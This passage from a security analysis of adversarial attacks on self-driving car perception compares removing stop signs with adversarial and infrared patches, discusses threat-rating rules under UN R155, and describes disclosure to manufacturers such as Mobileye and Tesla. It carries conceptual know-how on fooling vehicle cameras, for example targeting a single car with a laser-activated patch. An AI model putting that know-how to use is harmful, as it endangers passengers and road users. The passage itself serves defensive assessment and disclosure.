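Removing a sign might score 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, compared with 1, 3, 0, 1 and 0 for the patch from a published model. Removal scores lower on the first two factors and the same on the rest. If the damage scenario is a car that fails to stop, and the car uses no map, removal is the easier way to cause it. The sceptics are right in this case, and a manufacturer that spent its whole budget on patch detection would leave the easier attack open.

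The argument fails where the consequences differ. In the JackZebra simulations, a screen led a car to another destination, which taking down a stop sign cannot do. Paint on a lens is more likely to make a car stop than to make it confuse one sign with another. The argument also doesn't hold for every car. If a car stops because its map lists the sign, removing the sign has no effect. A patch that hides the sign would also fail against that car, but one that creates a false obstacle might still work.

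Dominance also doesn't account for the ability to target one car, which an attacker might value most. Removing a sign affects every driver on the road, while a laser-activated patch can affect one car. In the formula, this narrower effect counts against the patch because its set of consequences is smaller, even though it is the patch's main advantage for someone who wants to harm a particular passenger.

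Attacks also differ in how easily people can notice them. People can see a sticker and take over the wheel, as *Invisible Reflections* (2024) points out, but they cannot see an infrared pattern. Residents and road crews would easily notice a missing sign, though a driver new to the area might not. The difference is therefore greatest after an infrared attack, when an investigator finds an intact sign and no sticker.

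Supporters also give the sceptics a weaker reply, which is that patterns are reusable. An attacker still has to visit each sign to put up a copy, just as a vandal has to visit each sign to remove it. Reuse helps when the pattern moves, for example on clothing or on the back of a vehicle, or when an attacker can use one lamp at many junctions.

Crude attacks on the sensors themselves have a long history. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, presented in 2015, used hardware costing less than $60 to blind a Mobileye camera and to jam and deceive a LiDAR in the laboratory. Its attacker was outside the car, which the researchers considered the most realistic position. Zimmer and colleagues argue that jamming a camera on a moving car requires precise aiming and disables the whole vision system, so it cannot change the meaning of a single sign.

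The dispute affects what work a manufacturer does. If altered signs are only a safety problem, engineers can add damaged and dirty signs to their tests and measure the average error. If they are also a security problem, engineers have to include patterns computed to fool their model, and repeat the tests when researchers publish a better method. Removing a sign is easy, which is a reason to rate some patches as irrelevant when assessing individual attack paths, but not to leave the camera out of the analysis.

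Breier and Hou's rule for evidence would also be useful for perception. When an attack has a major or severe impact and exploits something that all units share, they accept a claim of resistance only with test results. They wrote the rule for secrets and checks in hardware, but cars with the same software also share a perception model. Under this rule, a manufacturer could not rate a patch attack as infeasible merely because the model is secret.

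### Telling the manufacturers

In coordinated disclosure, researchers inform the companies concerned before publishing. With an ordinary software flaw, they can usually show the failure on the product, and the company can fix the code. Most researchers who study perception attacks have tested a public model, so they can only warn a manufacturer that its own model may fail in the same way. The manufacturer also has no single fix that would remove the weakness.

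Zimmer and colleagues notified Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla about their infrared pattern attack, along with Sony and OnSemi, which make image sensors. They chose companies whose systems resembled the one in their threat model and sent them the findings and the proposed detector. The notices didn't report a failure in any company's product, so each recipient would have had to reproduce the attack on its own cameras to find out whether it was affected.

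Their ethics statement mentions no replies from the companies but refers to a web page where they track responses. A reply from one company might not settle much anyway, because the decisions are split among several. A sensor maker can offer a part that ignores infrared light, a camera supplier chooses which part to use, and the car manufacturer decides how much night vision to give up. Under UN R155, only the car manufacturer has to answer to an approval authority for the result.

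Companies have given more specific answers when notified about tests on real cars. Mobileye, for example, responded to McAfee about its newer cameras, and Tesla responded to Tencent about the driver's ability to intervene. Wang and colleagues agreed to keep the cars anonymous. Such an agreement may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it prevents owners of the car that missed two altered stop signs from learning that they own it.

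Publishing an attack also changes the rating. The code and photographs that Zimmer and colleagues released help manufacturers test their own systems, but they also help people who want to repeat the attack. Under Breier and Hou's method, a manufacturer must reconsider its earlier decision when an attack on a component family is published, and must watch for such publications for as long as it supports the car.

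Detecting attacks on cars in use is harder for manufacturers than following published research on attacks. UN R155 requires them to detect attacks and be able to analyse them afterwards, but a log of network messages shows nothing unusual when a car reads a manipulated sign. To meet the requirement for attacks on perception, a manufacturer would have to keep camera images from places where the car's reading contradicts its map or the readings of other cars. Keeping these images raises storage and privacy questions that network logs largely avoid.
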